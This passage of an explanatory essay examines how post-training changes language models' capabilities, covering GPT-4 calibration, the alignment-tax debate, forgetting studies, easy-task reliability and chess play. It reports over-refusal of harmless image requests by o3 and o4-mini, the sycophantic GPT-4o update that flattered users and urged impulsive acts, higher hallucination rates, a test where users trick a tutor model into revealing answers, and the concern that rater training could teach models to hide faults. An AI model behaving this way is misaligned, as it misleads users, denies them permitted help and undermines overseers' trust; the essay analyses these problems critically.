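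Those totals still give a lower bound on how many answers changed. By the exam lengths in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the falls on the 15 exams add up to 68 answers and the rises on the other 13 to 61, so at least 68 of some 3,300 answers went from right to wrong. The average rose by 0.3 points if each exam counts equally, but fell by about 0.2 if each question does. Both changes are close to zero, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about the average but doesn't show whether any particular skill got worse.

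The test setup also helped the base model. Every prompt included solved questions with explanations, which showed the model what to do. OpenAI left out the essay and free-response questions because how it sampled those answers probably favors a model that follows instructions. The comparison therefore measures what the two models can do with help, not what they do by default.

GPT-4 did get clearly worse in one respect, its calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates as 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. The base model was highly calibrated, but OpenAI writes that calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

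Preference training can make a model overconfident without making it less accurate. Suppose that on a group of questions, the base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right on 70% of them. Suppose also that the reward favors A by 0.5 on every question, whether or not A is right. Under the formula for preference training, with β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 86%. The model still picks A, which is still right on only 70% of the questions.

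*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small model from the Qwen 3 family. SFT gave the model well-calibrated confidence, and RL and DPO made the calibration worse. In the classification tasks, DPO favored the same correct labels that SFT used, so the difference came from the training method. A model does best under SFT when its probabilities match how often each answer is correct, but under RL that rewards only correct answers, it does best by putting all its probability on the likeliest answer.

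Calibration is easy to overlook as a capability, but it helps people decide when to check a model's answer. Developers who use a model's probabilities to flag doubtful cases would find the finished GPT-4 less useful than its base model, even if both had the same exam scores.

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can also miss regressions that appear during training and later disappear. An early version of GPT-4 refused to help a user find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI then added a reward for answering safe requests, and a later version listed places to buy cheap cigarettes, along with a health warning. The regression was gone by GPT-4's release, at least for that prompt.

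### Can the tax be negative?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic speak of "alignment bonuses", and their results led to a broader argument. Some alignment researchers think the best safety techniques will be those with a negative alignment tax, because companies would adopt them for commercial reasons. The usual example is RLHF, which made chatbots less toxic and also so much more useful that all the leading developers adopted it.

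Critics reply that this depends on choosing a convenient baseline. People who rate answers usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. To measure how much capability harmlessness training removes, one should compare the model with another trained only for helpfulness, rather than with a base model that barely follows instructions. The helpfulness-only model might well be the most capable of the three.

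Bai and colleagues found some evidence that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. They trained reward models on helpfulness data alone and on harmlessness data alone, and each did worse than chance when judging the other quality. The conflict was milder in large models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

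Another objection is that "useful" and "aligned" overlap so much that a gain in one is hardly evidence about the other, since a base model that ignores its instructions is neither. Most users could also miss a real alignment tax if, for example, the base model occasionally wrote brilliant code, given the right prompt and some luck, while the aligned model always wrote competent code and never anything better. Anthropic's test with a hundred tries per problem is some evidence against this, since the large RLHF model stayed ahead even when a single success was enough. But the test used HumanEval, whose short exercises leave little room for brilliant code.

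Even if every test score rose, spending on alignment had an opportunity cost if the company could have improved its model more cheaply in some other way. Good scores from an RLHF model are also weak evidence about whether a much more powerful system will be harder to build safely than unsafely. Raters can reward only what they recognize as good, so the same training could teach a model to hide its faults.

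In these measurements, RLHF didn't lower the average scores of Anthropic's larger models or of GPT-4, and it improved their performance on prompts without worked examples. Whether this counts as a negative alignment tax, meaning a net gain in capability from alignment training, depends mostly on the baseline.

### Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026

More recent reports from OpenAI show that regressions can remain after a developer's own testing. OpenAI's (2025) system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, a document on safety tests released with the models, compares them mainly with an earlier reasoning model, o1. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o1 made things up on 16% of questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI expected a high rate from o4-mini because smaller models store less factual knowledge. It attributed o3's rate to the model making more claims overall,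 both right and wrong, but said the cause needs more research.

The published numbers fit that explanation fairly well. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. If these rates and the hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 gave no answer to 37% of questions and o3 to only 8%. Out of every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 could have produced these results without losing any of o1's knowledge. It may just guess more often, which is still a regression for someone who relies on the model to say when it doesn't have the answer.

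The comparison can't show which training stage was responsible, because OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale RL but didn't publish results for their base models or the stages in between. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, since PersonQA is internal to OpenAI. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no further details about it. Open models such as Olmo 3 are easier to check, because anyone can run new tests on their intermediate versions.

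OpenAI's written summaries also leave out some declines that are visible in its tables. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini were on par with GPT-4o in refusing requests for images. That is true of harmful requests, where GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 96% of the time and the newer models 98%. But GPT-4o complied with 86% of harmless requests, o4-mini with 64% and o3 with 55%. In another test, OpenAI used the system message to instruct each model to act as a math tutor and not reveal an answer, then had a user try to trick it. o1 resisted every time, o3 91% of the time and o4-mini 69%. In the text, OpenAI describes o3 as similar to o1 at following instructions in the right order of priority.

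On April 25, 2025, a few days after publishing that system card, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update that made OpenAI's model more sycophantic is better evidence about post-training than the comparison of o3 with o1. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it makes such updates by starting from a pretrained base model and then applying SFT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and found that its changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

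A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same, as a simple average shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Both answers average 0.7, so the combined reward no longer favors the candid one. If the ratings count for slightly more than half of the total, the flattering answer gets the higher reward.

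OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release, which came when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the offline tests missed the problem, and OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a sample of users liked the update. Their approval was weak evidence, because the training had just rewarded the model for winning that kind of approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and add guardrails for honesty.

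Writing quality can decline in a similar way because it is hard to score. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that, at a meeting with developers in early 2026, a questioner told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy". Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his reply, "I think we just screwed that up." Altman said that OpenAI had chosen to focus on technical abilities such as coding and reasoning, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

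Altman's answer confirms that a newer model can write worse than an older one, but it doesn't show that post-training removed a skill. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, and Altman described a choice of priorities, which could have affected any stage of training. To find the cause, someone would need to give the same writing prompts to GPT-5.2's base model and each later version, then have readers judge the results without knowing which version wrote them.

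## Question-by-question comparisons of released models

OpenAI's published totals for GPT-4 show that at least 68 exam answers went from right to wrong, but not which answers or exactly how many. When a developer releases a model's weights from both before and after a training stage, anyone can give the two versions the same questions and count the changes. Harmon and colleagues did this for almost 30 combinations of model and training.

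### Counting changed answers

On a test of N questions, let aᵢ be 1 if the model got question i right before training and 0 if it didn't, and let bᵢ be the same for the model after training. Forgetting (F) is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i(1-b_i) \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-a_i)\,b_i$$

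The change in accuracy is BT − F, where BT is the share of questions that go from wrong to right and F is the share that go from right to wrong. An unchanged score therefore shows only that the two shares are equal, and both could be 1% or 20%.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Out of every k guesses, one is right and k − 1 are wrong, so a model with accuracy A has made lucky guesses on a share (1 − A)/(k − 1) of the questions. Multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate after it gives an estimate of how many questions go from right to wrong by chance:

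$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-A_{\text{pre}})(1-A_{\text{post}})}{k-1} \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

The estimate for changes from wrong to right comes to the same number, so Harmon and colleagues subtract equal amounts from F and BT.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. F is then 10%. Subtracting the chance estimate of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, leaves 8%. Harmon and colleagues gave about 6% for this example in 2025, and the figure remains in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. It looks like a slip in the example, since their own formula gives 8%.

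A more serious problem is that the formula subtracts too little. It applies the overall error rate after training to every lucky guess, but a question that the model had to guess before training is more likely than most to need a guess afterwards. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores about 70%. If it takes the test twice with no training in between, each guess has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of being right the first time and wrong the second, which amounts to 7.5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers even though it hasn't changed.

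Real models probably do better than this, because they often repeat the same wrong answer instead of making a new guess. But an adjusted figure of a few percent still doesn't necessarily indicate forgetting.

### Could random sampling produce the changes?

Like guessing, random sampling adds noise. Harmon and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so some answers would change between runs even without any training.

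They ran every test at least three times, and the overall results usually varied by less than one percentage point between runs. But if random slips change 5% of answers in every run, the results will be stable and still 5% too high.

In a second, more useful check, Harmon and colleagues recounted using only questions on which two runs of the old model agreed with each other and two runs of the new model did too. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right, both before and after training. With one run of each version, it goes from right to wrong 9% of the time. Among cases that pass the agreement filter, this falls to about 1%. If the model's chance is 50% instead, the rate is 25% with or without the filter, although fewer such cases pass. The recount gave much the same pattern as the original method, so random slips are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

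INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, gives the best indication of how much noise remains. RL training hardly improved its mathematics scores, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the model stayed largely the same. After the adjustment for guessing, it lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%, so sampling seems to add about one percentage point to each figure for a strong model. Weaker models are less consistent and probably have more noise, so a loss of 2% or 3% is hard to interpret, but a loss of 15% is mostly real.

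### Where the losses and gains were

Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks according to their main text, though an appendix to the later version lists 18. They divided the benchmarks into nearly 100 smaller tests in nine categories. They call forgetting low if it affects under 10% of questions, moderate from 10 to 20%, and high above 20%.

The table compares two models derived from the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. One is the instruction-tuned version, and the other is QwQ, which the same company trained to reason at length. The figures are percentages of all questions in a category.

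| Category | Lost, instruction tuning | Gained, instruction tuning | Lost, reasoning training | Gained, reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Language | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Logic | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
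| Mathematics, written answers | 3.9 | 18.6 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| All | 6.7 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

Overall accuracy, adjusted for guessing, rose only from 72.3% to 74.3% after instruction tuning. This small change combines large gains in mathematics with losses in culture.

Other models show a similar pattern. After instruction tuning, the general Qwen2.5 models lost between 6.7% and 8.5% of answers, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost 10.8% overall and 25.3% in culture. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with extra pretraining on code, losses exceeded gains at all four sizes tested. The smallest lost 13.0% and gained 7.4%.

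The "culture" category in Harmon and colleagues' comparison contains only two tasks, both from a benchmark called BBH: one on whether statements about sports are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general-knowledge questions, but also reading comprehension and counting objects. Results in these categories are therefore weak evidence that post-training makes models forget facts about the world in general. On the liberal arts questions, which cover subjects like history, law and geography, the two large models in the table lost only 3 to 5%.

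Instruction tuning caused less forgetting in larger models on average. Losses fell from 8.5% of questions in the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to 6.7% in the 32-billion-weight one, even though the larger base model had more correct answers to lose. As a share of the questions each base model answered correctly, losses fell from 17% to 9%. But the worst categories did not improve with size. Losses in knowledge rose from 6.8% in the smallest model to 23.4% at 14 billion weights, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion.

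Further training of models that already followed instructions had more varied results. Training on small sets of worked solutions did little damage. The LIMO models, trained this way, lost about 3% of answers, not far above the noise in INTELLECT-2. Some larger runs on narrow data did much worse. Two models trained on reasoning about code lost 15% and 18%, while OpenThinker2, trained on a broader mix, lost 2.9%.

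### Wrong answers or wrong format?

The most striking exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. It lost 21.4% of answers and gained 6.7%, while other reasoning models trained from base models lost between 5% and 9%. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The result was less extreme when they extracted the answers with another language model instead of a program that looked for a fixed pattern.

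The code models had related problems. When the options were numbers, one model answered with the number instead of the letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. These are regressions for a user who asked for a letter, but they don't show that the model has lost the knowledge needed to answer. Harmon and colleagues make the same point about their measure in general.

The comparison also depends on how the testers prompt each model. Harmon and colleagues gave base models solved examples to show them the format, and gave instruction-tuned models written instructions to reason step by step. This is fairer than using the chat prompt for every model. When they used the chat prompt on models with extra pretraining in code or mathematics, forgetting appeared much larger, mostly because the models answered in the wrong format.

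The test is still unequal because the base models had to answer MMLU, which supplies most of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, without writing out any reasoning. Some of the 15.9-point gain in that category may therefore come from letting the tuned model write out its reasoning. The same advantage could hide losses elsewhere, if reasoning helps a model recover an answer it would no longer give immediately.

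### The instruction-tuning tax on code

Programmers use language models for tasks that don't look like conversation, such as infilling, in which the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes what goes in between. Base models for code learn this during pretraining, with special markers to show where the gap is. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a different skill, answering a request with a complete reply.

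*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two code model families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Its largest infilling test, SAFIM, has 17,720 problems in four programming languages.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SAFIM fell only from 48.0% to 46.4%, but nearly a quarter of the outcomes changed. Its answers went from right to wrong on 2,144 problems and from wrong to right on 1,868.

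To check whether such a difference could be chance, Chang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the problems whose outcome changed. If tuning made no difference overall, losses (L) and gains (G) should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how uneven the split is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|L-G|-1)^2}{L+G}$$

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is 18.9, so the small net loss is probably real. For the 1.5-billion-weight version, with 1,696 losses and 1,805 gains, it is only 3.3, which is below that threshold. The test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so it can't establish that any of the 2,144 individual losses is permanent. Random variation would also produce changes in both directions.

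Larger models did worse on this test. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 69.7% to 57.4%, and the 33-billion-weight DeepSeek model from 64.3% to 11.0%. The steep DeepSeek drop suggests the model had stopped doing the task in the expected form. Chang and colleagues read 50 failures from each of several mid-sized models and found that the tuned ones often wrote too much. On SAFIM, extra code accounted for 10% of failures by the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek base model and 58% of those by its tuned version.

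Instruction tuning did help when the model had a written description to follow. On BigCodeBench, where the model completes a function from such a description, all seven tuned models beat their base versions. The results on a second infilling test, HumanEval Infilling, are harder to use. The smallest DeepSeek model's score there fell from 62% to 24%, but according to the published counts, it solved 103 problems that its base version missed and missed only 48 that its base version solved, so either the scores or the counts must be wrong.

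Chang and colleagues also tuned a model themselves. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen base model with a public recipe called Magicoder, first on 75,000 examples and then on 110,000 more, and tested 12 versions along the way. Scores on DS-1000, a set of data-science requests, stayed between 9% and 16% throughout the first stage and reached 38% by the end of the second. Scores on BigCodeBench fell from 39.7% in the base model to 38.2% after the first stage and 27.9% after the second.

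The average infilling score across three tests fell slightly in the second stage, from about 66% to about 65%. This is weak evidence of a decline, because SAFIM scores swung between 37% and 51% from one version to the next. The result of a single before-and-after comparison would have depended heavily on which version counted as "after".

### Answers that come and go during training

If scores can swing that much between versions, models must get some questions right during training and later get them wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this "temporal forgetting" in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*.

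They first compared each of 13 released reasoning models with the model it was trained from. To reduce random variation, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. On average, the answers to 9.5% of a benchmark's questions went from right to wrong. OpenR1-7B, for example, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. But its answers to 9.2% of the problems went from right to wrong, which is more than a fifth of the problems its starting model had solved.

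One benchmark, GPQA, inflates the average. It consists of four-option science questions, and losses on it averaged 14.8%, against 7.8% on OlympiadBench and 6.0% on MATH-500, where models have to write out an answer. Li and colleagues didn't correct for guessing. One small model, DeepScaleR, scored about 35% on GPQA before training and 37% after, while 15.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. A model that could reliably answer 14% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 35%, and if it guessed again on a second attempt, 16% of the questions would go from right to wrong. Guessing could therefore account for DeepScaleR's entire loss. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because even a small change in the weights can change which option the model guesses.

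Li and colleagues then trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves on about 4,000 mathematics problems, using RL in some runs and SFT in others. They saved eight versions (checkpoints) from each run and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint got right but the last one got wrong. These made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions on a benchmark. Their abstract describes these percentages as shares of the final errors, but those shares would usually be larger. For example, the 6.4% of questions is about 32% of that model's final errors.

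The 56.1% is also from GPQA, and it is less impressive than it looks. A program that picked one of the four answers at random at each of eight checkpoints would get 65% on this measure. It would be wrong at the last checkpoint 75% of the time, and in 87% of those cases it would have been right at an earlier checkpoint. The measure also tends to rise when researchers save more checkpoints, since each one is another chance to get a question right.

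The OlympiadBench figures, between 15% and 19%, are better evidence because guessing rarely produces a correct written answer. But a model that can almost solve a problem may succeed at one checkpoint and fail at the next without having learned or forgotten much.

Another experiment shows that at least some of the losses are real. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread evenly over all eight, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. Spreading the samples raised the score by more than 19 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 13 and 4 points on two other problem sets. Spreading them would make no difference if every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, so earlier checkpoints must have had a better chance than the last one on some problems. The AIME has only 30 questions, though,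 so 19 points is about six problems.

### Counting changes in behavior

All these studies count right and wrong answers. Thede and colleagues define forgetting more broadly in CapTrack, as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, its default behavior or how reliably it carries out instructions. They combine 28 benchmarks and 52 measures, including answer length, refusals and citations, and use language models as judges for 14 of them.

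Thede and colleagues audited models that others had tuned, and they also trained seven released models further on general data mixed with legal or medical data. These seven models had 4 to 80 billion weights and already followed instructions. Thede and colleagues reported every result as a relative change, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

Instruction tuning reduced performance the most. When the amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings were matched, the average change was −12.66% after instruction tuning and −2.71% after DPO. The table shows some of the largest changes after instruction tuning in the legal experiments, averaged across the models in each family.

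| Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Keeping track of a conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempting incomplete requests | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Answer length | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The Qwen models were much more stable on most of these, with answer length down by only 3.4%. But like Llama, they were weak in other languages. Llama's performance on multilingual tests fell by as much as 29.4%.

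Some of the changes in the table may not be regressions. A lawyer may well prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and declining an incomplete request can be better than guessing what the user meant. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. An average that combines these changes with losses in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, and the results for individual measures are more informative.

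Applying DPO after instruction tuning restored part of what the models had lost. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant information went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Problems with keeping track of a conversation improved but didn't go away. But DPO used alone made Llama 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different stages of training. Harmon and colleagues' figures for instruction tuning cover the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In CapTrack, a finished assistant went through another round of training, which could overwrite behaviors its developer had trained into it.

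### Finding the cause

Harmon and colleagues tried to work out why some reasoning models forgot more than others. They grouped the models by the variety and amount of their training data, and by whether the developers used SFT or RL. Models forgot more when their training data was narrow and less when there was little of it. The amount of forgetting seemed about the same for SFT and RL. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the choice of data matters more than the training method.

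This is plausible, but the released models differ in too many ways to settle it. A model trained only on code may also have a different starting point, a different teacher and a longer training run than one trained on a broad mix. With only a few models in each group, any of these differences could produce the pattern.

Chang and colleagues' results show that blaming a whole training stage for a regression can be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen code model scored 39.7% on BigCodeBench before instruction tuning. Its developer's own tuned version scored 46.5%, and the version tuned with the Magicoder recipe scored 27.9%. Both versions were instruction-tuned from the same weights, so the difference must come from the recipes. Because the developer hasn't published its training data, we can't tell which differences between the recipes were responsible.

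Thede and colleagues could go further because they did the training themselves. When they replaced the legal data with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3 and kept everything else fixed, some abilities held up better and others worse, and neither dataset had a consistent advantage. Their matched comparison of instruction tuning and DPO is also much stronger evidence about those methods than a comparison of two companies' models would be. Researchers have to train both versions themselves and change one thing at a time to find out which ingredient causes a regression.

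## Outside tests on easy tasks

Counts of changed answers weight every question equally, but a new error on an easy question may hurt users more than one on a hard question. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers will probably trust it with 3913 + 92 and not check the result. Most outsiders have tested for such errors by sending prompts to finished models and grading the replies. Some of the best-known claims that models have become worse come from these tests.

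### Errors at every level of difficulty

The largest of these tests covers models that are now several generations old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used five kinds of task to test ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve of the BigScience collaboration's open BLOOM models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions | What makes a question hard |
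|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Reformat or edit some given information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

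Zhou and colleagues surveyed people to convert these measures into a single scale from 0 to 100, which estimates how many out of 100 average people would fail a question. Adding 24427 and 7120 has a difficulty of 35, and unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18. They gave every question to every model in 15 phrasings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and the internet.

They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that didn't answer the question.

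Tuned models were correct more often than base models, and their results depended less on how the questions were phrased. But they also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided fewer questions. Suppose a base model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and avoids 40. After tuning, it gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and avoids 5. Of the questions it doesn't get right, the share it answers wrongly rises from 43% (30 of 70) to 90% (45 of 50).

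Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty, even among easy questions, in which a model could be relied on either to answer correctly or to decline. The only exception was GPT-4 on the easier science questions, where it was almost perfect. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

Human checking didn't make up for this. In a second survey, people checking models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Their checking was dependable enough only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check.

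### Did the easy tasks get worse?

A press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València, where several of the researchers work, described an "alarming" trend in which reliability had worsened between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This would mean that newer models fail at simple things older ones could do only if accuracy on easy questions were lower after tuning than before. Models can fall short of full reliability on easy questions without such a drop.

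One of the study's measures invites this confusion. Zhou and colleagues report that tuned models have lower "difficulty concordance", which is high when a model succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at everything beyond it. Roughly speaking, it measures how steeply success falls as questions get harder. These invented results show how it can decline without any loss:

| | Easiest | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
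|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned model | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The base model's success rate falls by 50 points between the first two levels, while the tuned model's never falls by more than 10 from one level to the next. The base model is therefore more concordant, even though the tuned model scores higher at every level. The tuned model's errors are harder to predict, which matters to users, but the tuned model hasn't become worse at easy questions.

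Comparing the base and tuned GPT models can't show whether such a loss occurred, because the comparison mixes the effects of tuning and size. The four base models range from 350 million to 175 billion weights, while the tuned ones all have 175 billion or an undisclosed number. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), an evaluation of open-ended scientific analysis that uses the study as a test case, compares base and tuned models within each family and then gives the three families equal weight. The main findings hold up in this analysis, but the GPT base and tuned models still differ in size.

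BLOOM and LLaMA provide better evidence, because they include nine base models that can each be compared with a tuned version of the same model. Zhou and colleagues used these pairs to separate the effects of tuning from those of scale. Tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues report improvement on hard questions and persistent problems with easy ones, but no fall in accuracy on easy questions. The study is therefore good evidence that tuning increased wrong answers, but it provides no evidence that tuning made models less able to do easy tasks.

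Whether the extra wrong answers are a regression depends on what they replaced. Base models mostly avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which is not really caution. When the tuned models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, although this improvement was inconsistent. But the extra wrong answers made failures harder for users to spot, because a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed while irrelevant text is obviously useless.

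The averages could still hide a loss. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and the base LLaMA models could answer some easy questions only when the phrasing was carefully chosen. Suppose a base model gets an easy addition right 90% of the time with one phrasing and 10% of the time with each of 14 others, for an average of about 15%. If its tuned version gets 70% with all of them, the average (Thede and colleagues' "will" score) has risen by 55 points, while the best result (their "can" score) has fallen by 20.

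Zhou and colleagues published all the replies, so someone could check this by choosing the best phrasing for each model on some of the easy questions and comparing each pair on the rest. The comparison would still be flawed for four of the nine pairs, because the base and tuned models ran on different systems. The three base LLaMA-2 models and the largest base BLOOM model ran on outside services, while their tuned versions ran on the researchers' own computers, the BLOOM one in compressed form. That leaves the five smaller BLOOM pairs, whose tuned versions had instruction tuning but no preference training.

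### Easy mistakes by reasoning models

The study doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering. In a later document of examples, Zhou and colleagues tried four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The o1-preview model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The two reasoning models also took 50 to 140 seconds to answer very hard questions and got them wrong, rather than declining to answer.

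These examples show that a reasoning model can fail at a task much easier than one it has just done. They don't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues picked them to illustrate the problem. They also don't suggest that training models to reason caused it. Llama 3.1, an ordinary model with 405 billion weights, missed an anagram of "yummy" too, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed an easy geography question after solving a hard one. To find out whether reasoning training makes models worse at easy questions, someone would have to give a large set of such questions to a reasoning model and to the model it was trained from.

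Some famous failures on easy tasks have disappeared. Earlier models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a chess columnist for The Spectator found that current models count them correctly. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because it is a single well-known question and developers have every reason to make sure their models can answer it.

### The chess puzzle

Chess is a much more dramatic case of a skill that seems to vanish. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a piece of text instead of replying to a chat message. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the model the written record of a game so far and used its continuation as the next move. It beat Carlini, a casual player, and played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. GPT-4, a chat model that OpenAI had released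 half a year earlier, couldn't get through a game against Carlini without several illegal moves.

A forum post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, puts the completion model's strength at about 1800 Elo. Elo is the rating system that chess players use, and 1800 is the level of a strong club player. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

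$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (Hackaday, 2024) reports that the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played competitively against Stockfish. OpenAI's newer chat models did far worse.

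Some of the gap came from illegal moves. The forum post cites tests by Adam Karvonen in which illegal moves accounted for many of GPT-4's losses to the completion model. A model that makes an illegal move 1% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves without one (0.99⁴⁰). At an error rate of 5%, the chance falls to 13%. If the test counts an illegal move as a loss, a model could therefore play good moves most of the time and still lose nearly every game.

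Dynomight proposed four explanations. Large base models might learn chess and then lose the ability during instruction tuning. The completion model might have been trained on more chess games. Some network designs might suit chess better than others. Finally, different types of training data might compete, so that a model learns chess well only if games make up enough of its training data.

The first explanation fits the contrast between OpenAI's completion and chat models, but two other facts count against it. Carlini notes that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was itself instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't always destroy the skill. Dynomight also found a much smaller gap between base and chat models from other companies. If tuning were the whole cause, those companies' base models should have played well too. One reader of the forum post objected that Dynomight had given the base models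 a prompt written as an instruction, which doesn't suit them, so their real ability may have been higher.

Training data explains the difference between companies better. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, cites a December 2023 OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. A model that learns to predict strong players' moves will tend to play strong moves. But missing chess data can't explain why GPT-4 played badly in chat, since GPT-4 was trained on these games.

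### Getting the chess back

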